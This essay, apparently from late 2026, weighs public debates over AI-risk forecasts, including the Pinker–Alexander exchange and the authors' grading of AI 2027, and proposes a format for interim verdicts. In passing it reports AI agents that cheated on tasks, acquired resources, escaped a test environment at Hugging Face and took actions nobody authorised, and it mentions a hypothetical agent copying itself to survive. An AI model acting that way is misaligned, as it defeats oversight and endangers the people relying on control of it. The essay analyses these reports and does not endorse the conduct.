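In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026), the political commentator Richard Hanania argued that the alarm was excessive. He compared the worrying incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes. Destroying the dummies in such a test doesn't show that cars on the road are inherently unsafe. Hanania accepted that the risk remained but claimed that people were underrating the case for optimism. His claim seems right for any test in which engineers deliberately turn off a system's safeguards to see what it can do. The comparison fits the July incident less well, because Hugging Face was a real company and the people running the test did not know that anything had got outside the test environment.

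Hanania also argues that the dangers of new technologies usually become apparent quickly, as they did with railways and aeroplanes. Early discovery gives people a chance to correct a danger. But the dangers of asbestos emerged slowly, and an early warning helps only if people can still act after the first serious failure.

A few days later, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* gave a verdict in the other direction. The headline covers everyone who doubts that AI is dangerous, but the article targets a narrower claim, that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to impress investors. The linguist Emily Bender had been making that argument since at least 2023, and the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling".

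The Nation has a good case against the theory that these particular reports are marketing. Outside investigators uncovered many of the incidents, and a man who resigns and attacks his employer doesn't seem to be advertising for it. Publicity of this kind doesn't seem to have pleased the public either. The share of American adults who told the pollster Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. None of this refutes someone who doubts that AI will take over the world. The Nation partly grants this, noting that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence and that people could do great harm by directing such agents on purpose.

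Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* replied for the sceptics in October. It objects that Coxon's and Hubinger's claims were old, and that people believed them because of who made them. A better probability wouldn't answer this complaint, which is about who counts as an expert. The tournament gives the complaint some support, since experts on their own subjects were no more accurate overall than superforecasters. But the experts did do better on AI, and the investigators' account of the incident doesn't depend on anyone's reputation as a forecaster.

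Yudkowsky and Soares marked the anniversary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year's events. It describes groups of agents that cheated on tasks, acquired resources and got access to the internet, and adds that the full extent of this became known only in August. These events support part of what the authors have long argued, that training can produce systems that pursue ends nobody asked for. They can't confirm the claim in the book's title, because it is about AI smarter than people and, by The Nation's account, these agents weren't. The paper's subtitle, "One Year Closer", would be true if such an AI is coming at all, whether or not it kills anyone.

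### Alexander and Pinker

The longest exchange of the autumn was between Alexander and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had expressed scepticism about AI doom in a 2018 book. In September, Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter, arguing that such debates are a poor way to find the truth. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the letter, he argued that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and recommended careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

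Alexander answered that Pinker had doubted at each stage that AI would get much more intelligent. By his account, Pinker first did so in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 both joined an argument over whether larger models would stop failing at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander said they would, and GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker noted that language models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

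A historian would want Pinker's own words for all three dates, because Alexander was paraphrasing an opponent and says only that Pinker "seems" to have believed this. The 2023 sentence is also compatible with steady improvement. But Pinker's admission resolves most of these doubts, since both men now accept that language models became more capable than Pinker had expected. This is one of the few predictions in the dispute to have been settled by agreement.

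Alexander's letter also addresses the open question. Pinker had written that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to superhuman machines. Alexander replied that "big" is ambiguous when comparing a short fat man with a tall thin one, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He cited research in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He said that each generation of AI has been better than the last, and that nobody has a good argument for why the improvement should stop just below the human level.

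That is a strong reply to the claim that machines can't become more intelligent than people in any meaningful sense, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about the desire to dominate. GPT-4's learning to count trophies isn't evidence about whether a much more capable system would try to take control. Pinker could be right about the desire to dominate even if he was wrong about every model since 2019.

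Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, starting with the *AI 2027* ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He pointed out that Alexander had put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three but had given no date. The complaint is fair, because a forecast of extinction with no date can never be shown to be wrong.

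Pinker then wrote that 2027, which was "about six weeks from now", was the year the forecasters had considered most likely. In the scenario, AI overtakes people in 2027 but the killing happens in mid-2030, as the passage Pinker quotes makes clear. A hurried reader could still take him to mean that the forecasters expected extinction in 2027. Everyone being alive on 1 January 2028 will not count against the scenario's ending, but whether AI has taken over AI research by then will matter a good deal.

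In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. On a logarithmic score, someone who gave 5% for 2027 would beat him by log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.75), or 0.34 bits, if such AI didn't arrive by then, and would lose to him by 2.3 bits if it did. He and Pinker would learn more from each writing down three such probabilities than from a debate, even one with money at stake.

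### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland publicly graded their own scenario before most of it was due, which forecasters rarely do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65.

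That figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. When they averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted only once, they got between 0.58 and 0.66. When they weighted all the predictions equally, the mean was 0.75 and the median 0.84. On a simple reading, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take 3.4 years at a pace of 0.58 and 2.4 years at 0.84, a difference of about a year. They preferred the method that made their forecast look worse and explained why, which is a good sign in a self-assessment.

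One of Lifland and Kokotajlo's clearest misses was their forecast of an 85% score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, by mid-2025. They described the actual progress as surprisingly slow. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later thought the lead was two months at most.

They found most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though readers have to rely more on their judgement for these. The scenario said that AIs in 2025 would work more like employees than assistants. The authors called this "fairly accurate", and cited the revenue and rapid growth of a programming agent. Those figures show that people wanted the agent, but not necessarily that it worked like an employee. The authors conceded that one passage deserved little credit because it was already true when they published it. Another passage predicted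 that there would be no more extreme incidents of AI misbehaviour unless users provoked them. They named a possible counterexample and left that prediction undecided.

A reader of the grading pointed out that graders can score predictions about test results or a company's revenue, but can't score the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. This method therefore can't grade the predictions that matter most to the question of catastrophe.

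One member of the team also thought they might have been too hard on themselves. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the writer explained that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because a study showing the opposite had not yet come out. The high starting figure made later progress look smaller and "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. This is a respectable defence by the standards suggested for Tetlock's experts, since the study is independent evidence. But the writer is correcting a colleague's grade, so an opponent should check the correction.

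In an outside check published in November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the scenario greatly overestimated how long a task AI can complete in real research. He used figures from inside OpenAI and Google and found that the gap was widening. His verdict is harsher than 0.65 partly because he measured performance on the messy work of companies instead of on tests. People who cite him against the forecasters are likely to leave out that he also called them "stunningly accurate" in many cases.

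Reports of the authors' changing dates show how quickly an interim verdict can become outdated. In January, 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported that the authors' new model put largely automatic programming in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than before. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) said that the authors had graded their predictions, found progress at two-thirds of the expected pace, and therefore moved AGI to between 2029 and 2032. But they had moved their dates during 2025, before the grading. If progress continued at the pace they found, AI would fully automate programming in about mid-2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's own median of 2029. By 10 November, Wennerberg reports, the authors expected an AI that could match an AI company's researchers sometime in 2027.

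These dates are not strictly comparable, because they refer to different milestones and some are medians, while 2027 was originally the single most likely year. Still, a writer who reported in January 2026 that the forecasters had moved away from 2027 would have had to report in November that they had moved most of the way back. Both reports would have been about changes in the forecasts rather than anything AI had done to the world.

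### For and against an interim verdict

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz concluded from the November forecasts that past predictive failures "are not what is important." He put the chance of AI able to automate AI research arriving in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He rejected any plan that would fail if it came that soon or if it didn't. Paul Christiano, who lost the olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, was by then warning of a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months.

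Mowshowitz is right that what happens next matters more than who was embarrassed last year. But most people can't evaluate the arguments themselves, so a forecaster's past failures are some of the only evidence they have about how much weight to give the next forecast. This is also the best argument for giving verdicts before the outcome is known. Governments have to decide now whether to regulate AI companies, and researchers have to decide whether to work for them. Both will rely on somebody's impression of who has been right so far, and a careful interim verdict is a better guide than a headline.

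Writing down views while the outcome is open also gives later historians a record of what people expected. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) wrote down his views in September so that he could look back at them in a year or two. He thought it possible that an agent would break into computing centres to copy itself and survive, but he did not think the world was anywhere close to that. If he is surprised later, his notes will show that he had not expected it. His forecast would be easier to score if he had included a probability and a deadline.

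The strongest argument against interim verdicts comes from the perceptron controversy, in which the early verdict against neural networks discouraged the research that would have corrected it. A verdict on AI could likewise stop people looking for the danger if it says AI is safe, or for remedies if it says doom is near. An interim verdict may also bias the person who gives it, since von der Beck found that even a plausible guess can produce hindsight bias.

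These objections apply mainly to verdicts on people or camps, and less to verdicts on single claims. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, for example, grades a set of forecasts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It marks as wrong his claim that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It leaves open his forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, noting that 18 months remain, and lists an intelligence explosion as pending. It also does not count two claims as successes despite favourable headlines, one of them because AI revenue was well behind the path he had projected.

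### What to write down

An interim verdict needs a claim, a date, a probability, the evidence, and a statement of what would reverse it. There are really two dates, the one on which the claim falls due and the one on which the writer gives the verdict. A historian at the end of November 2026 might fill in the form like this, with a probability that is only an illustration:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
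| Claim | By 31 December 2027, an AI company will have a system that can do the work of its own AI researchers. |
| Date of the verdict | 30 November 2026 |
| Probability | 35% |
| Evidence for | The AI Futures Project expects it in 2027. Christiano expects very rapid progress soon. |
| Evidence against | *AI 2027* ran at about 65% of its predicted pace in 2025. Naam finds that AI lags further and further behind forecasts in real work. |
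| What would reverse it | Above 60% if outside evaluators find a company where people mostly just check AI's research. Below 15% if Naam's gap is still widening in mid-2027. |

People most often leave out the last row, which has to be included before the evidence comes in, as it was for Christiano's olympiad bet.

"AI agents will take serious actions that nobody authorised" is true as of July 2026, and that verdict would change only if it turned out that someone had instructed the agents. "Language models will not become much more capable than they were in 2022" is false, and Pinker agrees. "AI will kill everyone by September 2036" is open. A writer can give a probability for it, but has to admit that all the evidence is indirect and that nobody would be alive to record the claim as true.

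For that claim, the writer should therefore choose conditions for reversing the verdict that people would survive to observe. One might be that companies repeatedly fail to regain control of agents after discovering what the agents are doing. In the other direction, one might be that much more capable systems run for several years under outside inspection, with their safeguards on, without anything like the July incident happening again. Coxon gave a claim and a date, and Hubinger added a probability. In the lines newspapers quoted, neither named anything that would change his mind.
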